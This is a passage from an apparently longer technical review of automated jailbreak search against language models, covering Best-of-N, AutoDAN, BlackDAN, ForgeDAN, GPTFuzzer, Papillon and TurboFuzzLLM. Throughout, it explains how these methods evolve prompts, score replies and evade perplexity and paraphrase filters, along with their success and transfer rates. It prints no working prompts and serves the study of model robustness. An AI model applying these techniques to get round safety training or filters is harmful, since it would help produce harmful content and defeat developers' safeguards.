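| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, second template | 90% | 100% | – |

Random search added nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the template alone was enough. It seems much more important on Llama 3, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. But a template that never succeeds alone may still bring a model close to complying, and the researchers didn't test random search without one. They also had to write a new template for GPT-4o, because the standard one scored 0% and random search barely improved on it.

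R2D2 is the clearest case in which knowing which template to use helped more than search. Its developers had trained it to resist suffix attacks, and searching with the standard template raised the success rate only from 8% to 12%. A template with a different structure reached 90% before the search changed any tokens.

The templates were also developed by trial and error. The researchers had tuned each rule in the standard template individually against GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4o, they edited a template by hand while watching how the model's probabilities changed on one example. This was variation and selection with a graded score, but people who knew a lot about jailbreaks chose the changes.

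GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. It gave full marks to some replies from Claude 2.1 that only repeated an outline with the blanks unfilled, and a simpler judge that applied fixed rules accepted them too. The two judges could also disagree widely, as they did on one of the weaker attacks on Llama 2, where one put the success rate at 76% and the other at 16%. But for the strongest attacks, the researchers compared four automated judges on ten models, and none gave a success rate below 86%. Those results don't depend much on the choice of judge, although all four could make the same mistakes.

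### Starting again every time

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a search without inheritance, in which every attempt starts from the original harmful request. Their program makes random changes to the request's surface, such as shuffling letters or altering capitals, while leaving it readable. It sends the result to the model, and a classifier checks whether the answer is harmful. The program stops at the first success or after *N* attempts. It doesn't need a graded score because it never compares failed attempts.

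The team tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. The method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Versions that altered images or recorded speech succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests, with up to 7,200 attempts.

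An attacker therefore didn't need cumulative selection to jailbreak these models on most of the requests. Starting afresh each time would be hopeless on the panel of switches, where only one setting in a million works, but many of the random variations of a request must have worked on these models, or the program would not have found one so often.

Some of the success was luck, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they refused on the previous attempt. Hughes and colleagues measured this by sending unaltered requests 500 times each. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 24% of the time, about 3.5 times the rate for repeating the unaltered request. The advantage was 3.5-fold and 22-fold on the other two models. When the team set the models' randomness to the minimum, the success of altered text requests fell by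 between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points. The alterations clearly mattered, but a success rate "within 10,000 attempts" also includes successes that come from chance over many attempts.

The same random edits worked far better when combined with prepared text than when applied to the bare request. Hughes and colleagues wrote an opening text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked on only 6.3% of requests by itself. Adding it to the random edits cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218. Against Cygnet, a model with extra commercial defences, random edits alone succeeded on 5% of requests. Adding instructions that the researchers had designed for that model raised the rate to 67%, although nine in ten of the answers counted as harmful also contained a notice that the defence had been triggered.

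### What the curve implies

Success rose with the number of attempts in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41.2% after 100 attempts, 62.7% after 1,000 and 78.0% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the figure by about 0.53. If this continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests.

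Each attempt at a given request has the same probability of success, *p*, so the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. The combined curve is flatter because *p* varies enormously between requests. Three requests with chances of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand will typically take about ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand attempts. Successes therefore become rarer as the search goes on, even though the chance for each remaining request hasn't changed. The curve mostly reflects how widely the requests differ in difficulty. These differences were fairly stable, since requests that were hard to get past one model tended to be hard to get past others.

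Defenders can use the curve to estimate the result of a large test from a smaller one. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000, and on text their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were usually too low for the most vulnerable models. The curve also has no point at which further attempts stop working, though each additional success takes more attempts.

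How far the power law can be extended is less certain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that averaging over requests with different success rates is well known to produce a curve that looks like one. Earlier in 2026, Halder and colleagues had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth when *N* is large. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. That is plausible for a set of 159 requests, because once only a few hard ones are left, the curve depends on the success rate of each. The 88% above is therefore only a rough guess.

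### Lucky prompts make poor parents

A program could do better by breeding from successful prompts, but only if those prompts are better than average and pass on what makes them better.

Successful prompts do seem to work better than the average random alteration. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are low for prompts counted as working jailbreaks, but higher than the rate for a random alteration. The comparison is easiest for recorded speech, where none of 480 random alterations worked on more than 4% of the requests, while the successful recordings worked again about 15% of the time. Part of that difference arises because easy requests are overrepresented among the successes.

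Altered copies of a successful recording are less likely to work. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, resending the same recording produced a harmful answer 14.6% of the time. Making the recording again with the same settings, which changed the waveform slightly but not audibly, cut this to 9.7%. Adding a "please" and a "thanks" to the spoken request cut it to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the alterations reduced it about tenfold. In Price's equation, the second term would be strongly negative, because a small mutation destroys most of what selection has gained. Hughes and colleagues concluded that methods that improve a prompt step by step may struggle to beat fresh sampling.

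They had tried two such methods on recorded speech. The first added alterations one at a time and kept whichever helped most. It improved results on the 60 requests it was tuned on, but not on others. The second was CMA-ES, an established evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the better ones. Its success rate showed no upward trend.

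This is weak evidence against breeding in general. Both methods searched for one alteration that worked on many requests, which is harder than finding a different one for each. Hughes and colleagues call the CMA-ES results preliminary and suggest that the model's probabilities would make a better score than the success rate. Open Sesame and the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues did use finer scores, and the random search results show improvements accumulating in text. None of these papers compares the same edits on the same requests with and without inheritance, which would be the most useful test.

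### A judge with ten thousand chances to be wrong

Repeated sampling gives both the model and the classifier judging its answers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful. After 1,000 attempts at a request, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. After 10,000 attempts, a false positive is almost certain. A program that stops at the first answer labeled harmful could then report nearly 100% success against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

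Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the classifier but rejected answers that were very short or merely restated the request, and people read every answer the classifier flagged. The standard was still lenient, because an incomplete answer counted as a jailbreak if it contained relevant information.

The manual checks also lowered some of the reported success rates. The search stopped once the classifier judged a response a success, so if a person later overruled it, the researchers counted the request as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. They attribute the plateau in success at large *N* on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this. A lenient classifier inflates the reported rate if nobody checks its decisions, but it can lower the rate if people check them only after the search has ended.

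### A token search from 2026

The developers of these commercial models have since replaced them, and results from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about their successors. In *GAS-Leak-LLM*, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) returned to Open Sesame's approach with two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B. Like Open Sesame's, their genetic algorithm evolves a universal suffix. It scores a reply by its similarity to a target answer minus its similarity to a standard refusal.

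The results are much weaker than Open Sesame's. The Llama model successfully answered 5.96% of 520 harmful requests without a suffix and at most 19.6% with one. Qwen's rate was 92.88% without a suffix and slightly lower with every kind of suffix the researchers tried. They describe Qwen as a base version that lacks the instruction training they credit for Llama's resistance. Qwen rarely refused even without a suffix, so there was little room for a suffix to raise its rate.

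GAS-Leak-LLM may have done poorly on Llama because of its scoring. It gives a score of −1 whenever it finds a refusal phrase, so unlike Open Sesame it can't distinguish a suffix that almost worked from one that clearly failed. It also used a population of only 10 suffixes and tested each on only 20 requests at a time. But the models and judges differed too, so we can't say which of these differences mattered.

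Suffixes worked better when they started as English sentences rather than random tokens. Random-token suffixes reached 11.96% on Llama, while the 19.6% came from suffixes that started as sentences a language model had made from random English words. The language model had no instructions to write a jailbreak.

Even these modest figures may be too high. Anifer and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak if it scored at least 0.6 on the same measure the search was optimizing, and they didn't use a second judge to catch flaws in that measure.

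## A genetic algorithm that starts from human-written jailbreaks (AutoDAN)

The suffixes Lapid and colleagues evolved were gibberish, which a defender can detect without knowing its purpose. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by starting from a human-written jailbreak and changing it only in ways that kept it readable. On one model, the starting jailbreak worked on 3.5% of harmful requests and the evolved versions worked on 65.6%. It is hard to say how much of this success came from the search itself, because people had already found the strategy it used.

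The name AutoDAN comes from DAN, or "Do Anything Now", a series of jailbreaks that appeared on Reddit in 2022. They ask a chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. In 2023, Sicheng Zhu and colleagues also used the name for a different attack, which builds readable text using gradients instead of a genetic algorithm.

### Perplexity filters

Liu and colleagues compared their program with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-based attack by Andy Zou and colleagues. GCG's suffixes are usually meaningless strings.

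A perplexity filter catches such strings because they are improbable. It uses a language model to calculate the probability of each token given the tokens before it, then combines the results into one number:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small and old language model. Their DAN prompt scored 23, which means GPT-2 was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens at every step. GCG's prompts averaged between 459 and 1,532, depending on the model under attack.

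Human-written jailbreaks pass this filter easily, but someone has to write them, and they may stop working when a developer updates the model. Liu and colleagues wanted a program that could write new ones that were just as readable.

### Evolving sentences and words

AutoDAN first has GPT-4 reword the DAN prompt many times, producing a population of prompts that share a strategy but differ in wording. AutoDAN then searches at two levels.

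At the upper level, AutoDAN keeps the best tenth of the prompts unchanged and picks parents for the remaining places at random, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be picked. Half the time, it cuts two parents at up to five sentence boundaries and swaps the pieces. It also has GPT-4 reword about one prompt in a hundred.

At the lower level, AutoDAN changes individual words. It gives each word, except very common words and proper nouns, the average score of all the prompts that contain it. It then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to reduce the influence of any unusual round. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. A word can score highly just by appearing in good prompts, much as useless mutations survived alongside helpful ones in EvadeML. AutoDAN runs five rounds of word changes for each round of recombination, and stops when the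 model's reply contains no refusal phrase or after 100 iterations.

The word changes are partly guided by earlier tests, because the program favors words that did well in them. GPT-4 can keep a paragraph coherent, but it has no information about which wordings the target model has accepted, so its changes are barely guided toward evasion.

### What the score requires

The fitness function measures how likely the target model is to begin its reply with a particular agreeable phrase. If the phrase consists of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the score of a jailbreak *J* combined with a request *Q* is

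$$S(J)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(r_j\mid J,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}).$$

Suppose the phrase has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0045, so the score is −5.4. If rewording the prompt doubles the first probability to 0.02, the score rises to −4.7. The model would still start with a different token 98% of the time. Someone who saw only its replies would probably notice no difference, but the program can keep the change and build on it.

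AutoDAN chooses parents with a softmax, which makes a prompt's chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Because the score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability *P*, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

$$\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}=\frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

A prompt that makes the agreeable phrase twice as likely is therefore twice as likely to become a parent.

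AutoDAN needs the model's probabilities for tokens that the attacker has chosen, including ones the model would almost never produce, but it doesn't calculate a gradient. Open models provide these probabilities, but many commercial services return only text, or probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, so AutoDAN can't run directly against them.

Researchers classify this access differently. Liu and colleagues describe AutoDAN as white-box, and *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) puts attacks that use output probabilities in the same category. *BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which both build on AutoDAN, label it gray-box and black-box respectively. The black-box label is misleading because an attacker who sees only replies cannot calculate AutoDAN's score.

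### AutoDAN against GCG

Liu and colleagues tested three open models on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Each program searched for a separate prompt for every request. The success rates below are based on GPT-4's judgments.

| Attack | Vicuna-7b | Guanaco-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written DAN | 33.9% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 23 |
| GCG | 87.5% | 97.5% | 43.1% | 459–1,532 |
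| AutoDAN, sentence level only | 95.0% | 94.6% | 58.5% | 37–40 |
| AutoDAN, both levels | 91.7% | 93.7% | 65.6% | 39–54 |

Llama 2 is the most informative target because the other two models were so weak that every automatic attack on them nearly reached the maximum. Adding the word level helped only on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. They acknowledge that the genetic algorithm did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt.

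To check the automated judges, five people read 50 of Llama 2's replies to GCG and decided by majority vote that 7 answered the request. GPT-4 accepted 12. It agreed with the people on 45 replies, and the other five were replies it had wrongly accepted. A simple check for refusal phrases also counted 7 successes, but it agreed with the people on only 38 replies. Its total matched theirs because it wrongly counted six replies as successes and missed six real ones, leaving only one success that both had identified. Many of the papers that followed AutoDAN relied on refusal phrases to judge success.

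### Readability came from the seed

A perplexity filter cut GCG's success from 87.5% to 35.2% on Vicuna, from 97.5% to 39.6% on Guanaco and from 43.1% to zero on Llama 2. It had no effect on AutoDAN's success. In a test of 100 requests to Vicuna, scored by checking replies for refusal phrases, a defence that paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the model reduced GCG's success from 97% to 6% and AutoDAN's from 97% to 68%.

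AutoDAN's score doesn't include perplexity, so selection did not favour readable prompts. The search made the prompts less ordinary, raising their average perplexity from 23 to between 39 and 54. They could still pass the filter because a person had written a readable seed and the program made only changes that tended to keep it readable.

Starting from a famous jailbreak may also have made AutoDAN's prompts easier to detect. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak*, ran the prompts through a public classifier that a developer had trained to recognise attacks of this kind. It flagged between 99% and 100% of them but none of the original harmful questions, so it was evidently responding to the jailbreak text around the question. AutoDAN's prompts probably kept much of what made the original jailbreak recognisable.

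### Transfer between models

AutoDAN's prompts also transferred to other models much better than GCG's. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked on 70.2% of requests to Vicuna and 67.5% to Guanaco, compared with 13.5% and 12.3% for GCG. But AutoDAN prompts evolved against Vicuna worked on only 6.5% of requests to Llama 2.

An attacker can therefore evolve prompts on an open model and try them on a service that doesn't expose its probabilities. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 72.9% of requests that used prompts evolved against Llama 2. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered fewer than 1%, as measured by the refusal-phrase check. OpenAI has since replaced both versions.

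Liu and colleagues suggest that readable prompts transfer better because they depend less on the quirks of one model. The better transfer could also come from the human-written seed, DAN, which already worked on about a third of requests to both Vicuna and Guanaco. Another of their experiments removes DAN, which helps separate the two explanations.

### Starting without a known jailbreak

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues began with a basic genetic algorithm and added the main components one at a time. They evolved every prompt against Llama 2 and then tried it on GPT-3.5.

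| Version | Llama 2 | Transfer to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN prompt, no search | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Basic search from another instruction | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Same search from DAN | 42.1% | 48.5% |
| With GPT-4's rewordings instead of random synonyms | 58.5% | 66.2% |
| With word-level search | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| GCG | 43.1% | 15.2% |

Without DAN, the search still succeeded on 28.1% of requests to Llama 2, eight times the rate for DAN alone. The prompts it found without DAN also transferred to GPT-3.5 about twice as well as GCG's, so DAN can't explain all of the transfer advantage.

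The replacement seed was still a human-written instruction, about as long as DAN, that told the model to respond to every query. Liu and colleagues do not report how often it worked by itself. The comparison shows that starting from a famous jailbreak added 14 percentage points over starting from a plainer one, but not how well the search would have worked from neutral text.

GPT-4's rewordings added slightly more than DAN did. Most of their benefit probably came at the start, because GPT-4 reworded only about one prompt in a hundred after that. In a separate test on 100 requests, creating the first population with random synonyms instead of GPT-4 lowered the success rate, again judged by refusal phrases, from 51% to 33%. A varied and coherent first population apparently mattered a great deal.

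Li and colleagues' program starts with 1,100 rewordings of the harmful question itself, with no jailbreak added. Half are made by substituting synonyms and half by rearranging the grammar. The program discards those that the model refuses, then breeds the rest for similarity to the original question. A rewording counts as a success if it avoids a refusal and scores at least 70% for similarity.

The original questions succeeded 1.4% of the time on Llama 2. The first population raised this to 58.4% before any breeding, and up to ten generations of evolution raised it only to 66.0%. For most questions, then, success depended more on variety and many attempts than on inheritance, as in Best-of-N.

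These success rates are hard to trust because responses were checked only against a list of refusal phrases. Rewording a question may have removed its harmful meaning, leaving the model no reason to refuse. Without the similarity requirement, the first population succeeded on every question against all three models tested, which is implausible for real jailbreaks.

### Selecting for harm and relevance together (BlackDAN)

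BlackDAN replaced AutoDAN's score with two scores that need only the text of the reply. The first is how strongly Llama Guard 2, a classifier that developers use to detect unsafe content, rates the reply as unsafe. The second is the similarity between embeddings of the reply and the request.

Each score catches errors that the other may miss. A refusal that restates the request may score as relevant, but it should not score as unsafe. The relevance score should filter out harmful answers to unrelated questions, which attacks that reward an agreeable opening often produce.

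BlackDAN uses NSGA-II, an established algorithm that ranks candidates by whether any other candidate beats them, rather than by the sum of their scores. Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for harm, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 for relevance. The third is worse than the second on both, so it ranks below it. Neither of the first two beats the other, so they share the top rank. When too many candidates have the same rank, the algorithm keeps those whose scores are least like their neighbours', which preserves a range of compromises in the population. BlackDAN varies prompts more simply than AutoDAN does, only swapping sentences between prompts and replacing random words with synonyms.

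Wang and colleagues report success on 93.8% of requests to Llama 2 and 96.0% to Vicuna, with GPT-4 as the judge and 5 out of 10 as the passing mark. On GPT-4, the success rate was 71.4% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but only 28.0% when judged by GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's replies that avoided a refusal were apparently of little use to an attacker, even though the search had selected for relevance.

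The benefit of the second score is unclear. On Llama 2, selecting for harm alone gave a success rate of 93.1%, measured by checking replies for refusal phrases, and using both scores gave 95.4%. That check doesn't measure whether the replies became more relevant, and Wang and colleagues compare relevance only against other attacks, not against selecting for harm alone. They also name stealth as an objective but define no score for it.

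### ForgeDAN and the newer models

ForgeDAN, from November 2025, widened the range of random changes. It picks from eleven kinds of edit to characters, words or whole sentences, and discards any result that differs too much from the seed. Its fitness function compares the reply's embedding with that of a harmful reference answer, which is similar to Open Sesame's method. An attempt counts as a success only if one classifier finds that the model complied and another finds that the content was harmful. The search is very small, with ten prompts per generation, five generations and two survivors each time, so it tests at most 42 different prompts per request.

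Cheng and colleagues report success rates for their method of 98.3% on Gemma-2-9B, 87.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 58.7% on DeepSeek-V3. AutoDAN's rates on the same models were 11.4%, 26.5% and 16.5%. On Gemma and Qwen, it did worse than unmodified DAN prompts, which had success rates of 23.7% and 40.6%.

A search that starts from DAN and keeps its best prompts would be unlikely to end up worse than DAN. AutoDAN could, because it selects for an agreeable opening rather than a harmful answer, but there is another reason to doubt the comparison. When Cheng and colleagues reused AutoDAN's prompts on new requests, the success rate reached 62.9% on one model, whereas the highest rate for any model on the original requests was 44.6%. Prompts should not do better on new requests than on those they were evolved for, so AutoDAN may not have run as its designers intended. ForgeDAN's results suggest that recent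 open models remain vulnerable to readable prompts, but they are poor evidence that ForgeDAN is several times better than AutoDAN.

Other descendants give language models a larger role. According to Dong and colleagues, LLM-Virus uses them to produce the variations and is designed to find prompts that transfer between models. GPTFuzzer uses a model to mutate prompts from a pool of human-written seeds.

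### Discovering a jailbreak or polishing one

On Vicuna and Guanaco, AutoDAN is best understood as refining an existing jailbreak. Its seed already worked on about a third of requests, and almost any automatic attack succeeded against both models. The human-written seed also already used role-play, which can weaken a refusal, and readable text, which passes a perplexity filter, so the search didn't have to find either technique.

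Llama 2 is different because an increase from 3.5% to 65.6% is too large to come from polishing the wording alone. When Liu and colleagues tried each evolved prompt on the next 20 requests in the collection, the success rate was 30.2%. The search had found wordings that weakened Llama 2's refusals in general, although they worked best on the original request.

It is harder to tell whether selection found those wordings or the program simply tried enough of them. In the example that Liu and colleagues plotted, the score stopped improving when the program could only recombine and reword sentences, but kept improving when it could also change individual words, so selection was accumulating small gains in that run. Across all the requests to Llama 2, however, changing individual words raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points, from 58.5%.

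Liu and colleagues don't report how many requests the first population could already jailbreak. They also didn't test having GPT-4 reword DAN the same number of times without any breeding. Dong and colleagues find that researchers studying evolutionary attacks often have the same problem, because they change the representation, the score and the query budget at once and so can't isolate what evolution contributed. AutoDAN gained so much from its seed and GPT-4's rewordings that a large sample of unselected rewordings would probably have achieved a good part of its success on Llama 2.

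## Fuzzing with a language model as the mutator (GPTFuzzer)

AutoDAN used GPT-4 mainly to write its first population, and it needed the target's probabilities to score each prompt. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to make every change and needed only the text of the target's replies. Its loop comes from AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer for software. Against Llama 2, the program raised the success rate of the best single jailbreak from 20% to 60%. Yu, Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the program one at a time, which showed how much its performance depended on choosing what to mutate next.

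### From files to sentences

GPTFuzzer evolves templates, which are jailbreaks with a gap for any harmful question. Yu and colleagues had noticed that a template that worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on the June version until they added text to the beginning. They concluded that training a model to resist known jailbreaks may leave it open to variations of them, and that a program could search for these variations.

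The pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. In each round, the program picks one as the seed, has a language model mutate it, inserts a question into the result and sends it to the target. A judge then classifies the reply as harmful or not. If it is harmful, the new template joins the pool and can become a seed itself. Otherwise the program discards the template.

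AFL can change bytes at random because much of a typical file is data that can take almost any value. For example, changing a few bytes of colour in an image still leaves a valid image. AFL also tests programs very quickly, so it can work even when most of its inputs are useless.

Random changes do more damage to a sentence. They usually produce a misspelling and hardly ever another valid sentence, and a fuzzer that builds on its own output would accumulate the errors. If each round changed 1% of characters, about 40% of five-letter words would contain a mistake after ten rounds. Each test also requires querying a language model, which is slow and often costs money.

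Yu and colleagues assumed that garbled templates would fail but didn't test this. Best-of-N later jailbroke several models with scrambled spelling, but it started from the original request each time, so errors didn't accumulate across attempts.

GPTFuzzer uses ChatGPT to mutate its templates. ChatGPT can write a new template in the style of an existing one, combine two templates, add text to the beginning of a template, shorten it or rephrase it. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same seed and the same kind of mutation can give a different result each time.

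To build a judge, Yu and colleagues put 100 questions into each of the 77 templates, labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies by hand, and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce the labels. On questions not used in training, RoBERTa's labels matched the human ones 96% of the time. GPT-4's labels matched 92% of the time, and those from a check for refusal phrases matched 71% of the time.

The judge outputs only yes or no, but the program can still get graded feedback from it. When the aim is a template that works on many questions, GPTFuzzer tries each new template on all 100 questions and uses the share of successes as its score, so a template that works on seven questions scores higher than one that works on three. This requires 100 queries for every template.

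### Choosing the next seed

A program that always mutates its best template may miss a better one that it has barely tried. One that treats all templates equally spends most of its queries on poor ones. Yu and colleagues started from a standard formula for this trade-off, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each seed the score

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}.$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward earned by the seed's offspring, *n* is the number of times the program has picked the seed, and *N* is the number of rounds so far. The first term favours seeds with a high average reward, and the second, weighted by the constant *c*, favours seeds that the program has rarely picked.

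Suppose the pool has two seeds and *c* is 0.5. After 100 rounds, the program has picked seed A 90 times for an average reward of 0.30, and seed B 10 times for an average of 0.10. With the bonus added, A scores 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 and B scores 0.10 + 0.46 = 0.56, so the program picks B despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.10, its bonus shrinks with each try, and the program returns to A after about eight more rounds.

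UCB tended to get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Yu and colleagues' own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a family tree. It starts at the root and moves to the child with the best UCB score at each branch. It sometimes stops before the end of a branch so that older templates can still be selected, and it gives smaller rewards to templates many generations from the root.

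### How much the seeds mattered

The best human-written template already worked on 99 of the 100 questions on both Vicuna and ChatGPT, so a search could improve little on it. On Llama 2, the best template worked on 20 questions, and none of the 77 templates worked on 46 of the 100 questions.

Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on Llama 2 from four starting pools. In one test, it attacked each of the 46 hard questions separately, with up to 500 queries per question. In the other, it looked for templates that worked on many of the 100 questions, with 50,000 queries in total, enough to test 500 templates on every question.

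| Starting pool | Hard questions jailbroken | Average queries per question | Best single template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Templates that had worked on any question | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best templates | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Templates that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds saved many queries on the hard questions, but with the larger budget, the templates that had never worked on Llama 2 eventually did about as well as the best five. On ChatGPT, too, the program started from three templates that had failed on every question and found one that worked on all 100. Even these searches started from jailbreaks that people had written. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates contained sound techniques, but in a form that was too weak or that the developers had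 trained the model to recognise.

The differences of a few points in the last two columns probably mean little. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, and it would be odd if templates that had never worked really made better seeds than templates that had worked.

As with Best-of-N, repeated attempts gave the judge many chances to make a mistake on the hard questions. It wrongly accepted 2.7% of failed attempts in Yu and colleagues' check, but the rate must have been far lower on Llama 2's refusals. In the search from failed templates, 25 questions remained unanswered after 500 queries each, so the judge correctly rejected all of the roughly 12,500 replies to them.

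The templates also worked on models the search had never queried. Yu and colleagues evolved templates against ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna at the same time, using 80,000 queries, and tried the best five on 100 new questions. At least one of the five succeeded on about 90% of the questions with Claude 2 and over 60% with GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these two models.

### What selection contributed

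Yu and colleagues then changed the selection rule, or allowed only one kind of mutation, and repeated the 50,000-query search on Llama 2.

| Version | Best single template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates, no search | 20% | 47% |
| Seeds picked at random | 37% | 55% |
| Seeds picked in rotation | 29% | 59% |
| Seeds picked by UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Full program, with MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |
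| Only combining two templates | 47% | 72% |
| Only adding text to the beginning | 39% | 65% |
| Only writing in the same style | 37% | 55% |
| Only rephrasing | 32% | 59% |
| Only shortening | 23% | 49% |

The search improved the best template by 40 percentage points, and 23 of those came from picking seeds by their record instead of at random. The 23 points understate the effect of selection, because even the random version kept only templates that had worked at least once. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version that mutated only the original 77 templates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from building on earlier successful mutations.

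The choice of mutation mattered about as much as the choice of seed. A program that could only shorten templates barely improved on the human-written ones, however well it chose its seeds.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved templates often share phrases and structure with their seeds, and that the program is poor at finding new kinds of attack. Rainbow Teaming later addressed this by keeping an archive of deliberately different attacks.

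### Starting with an empty pool

PromptFuzz applied GPTFuzzer's loop to prompt injection, while other researchers changed how the loop finds jailbreaks. *Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer of the same name that needs no human-written templates. Its mutator, GPT-3.5, first makes up to ten attempts at each question. It writes a template for that question from scratch, either giving the target model a role to play or placing the question in a fictional scene. Templates that work go into the pool. The fuzzer then makes up to 90 more queries for each remaining question, and can now also adapt templates from the pool.

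With GPT-4 as the final judge, Papillon's success rate was 58% against Llama 2, 80% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 82% against Gemini-Pro, although the paper's abstract gives 74% for Gemini-Pro. The best of five rival attacks, with the same limit of 100 queries, reached 52% against Llama 2 and did far worse against the two commercial models.

Inheritance seems to have added little on GPT-3.5, the only target whose results the paper's main text breaks down. Role-play alone succeeded on 76% of questions, and adding fictional scenes raised this to 86%. Both strategies, as the paper describes them, write each template from scratch. Letting the program adapt earlier successes added only four more points. Like Best-of-N, Papillon got most of its success on this target from repeated attempts, but it varied them in an informed way. GPT-3.5 was an easy target, and inheritance may have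 mattered more on Llama 2.

Papillon also relies on human knowledge, which the researchers moved from the seeds to the mutator's instructions. Those instructions use role-play and fictional scenes, both already familiar from human-written jailbreaks. The researchers concede that human knowledge guides the mutator but call the reliance "minimal", which is hard to accept when one of the two strategies alone succeeded on three quarters of the questions.

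### Spending fewer queries on bad templates

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, found GPTFuzzer too wasteful for practical use at Amazon Web Services because it tries every new template on every question, even when the template is plainly useless. Their version, TurboFuzzLLM, drops a template once it has failed on a tenth of the questions in a row. It also learns which mutations suit which seeds and adds five new kinds of mutation.

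In a comparison, TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer each had 4,000 queries for 200 questions and used the same mutator and judge. Against GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 28%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 100% and 58%.

The budget explains much of the gap. If every template takes 200 queries, 4,000 queries cover only 20 templates, so GPTFuzzer's search had barely begun when the budget ran out. A program that stops testing a template after 20 failures can reject ten times as many bad templates with the same number of queries. When Goel and colleagues turned off early stopping, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%, close to GPTFuzzer's. When they removed the learned selection rules instead, it fell only to 76%.

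In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, another team (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs without this constraint. They had each program generate 100 templates against each of twelve open models and tested every template on 520 questions. GPTFuzzer's best five templates succeeded on an average of 89% of questions and TurboFuzzLLM's on 84%. But when the programs attacked Llama 2 one question at a time, with 100 queries per question, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 questions and GPTFuzzer on 15, so TurboFuzzLLM's other changes seem to help too. The twelve models included Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which came out in 2025, so GPTFuzzer's approach still worked on open models two years newer than its original targets.

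### Mutating the chat template

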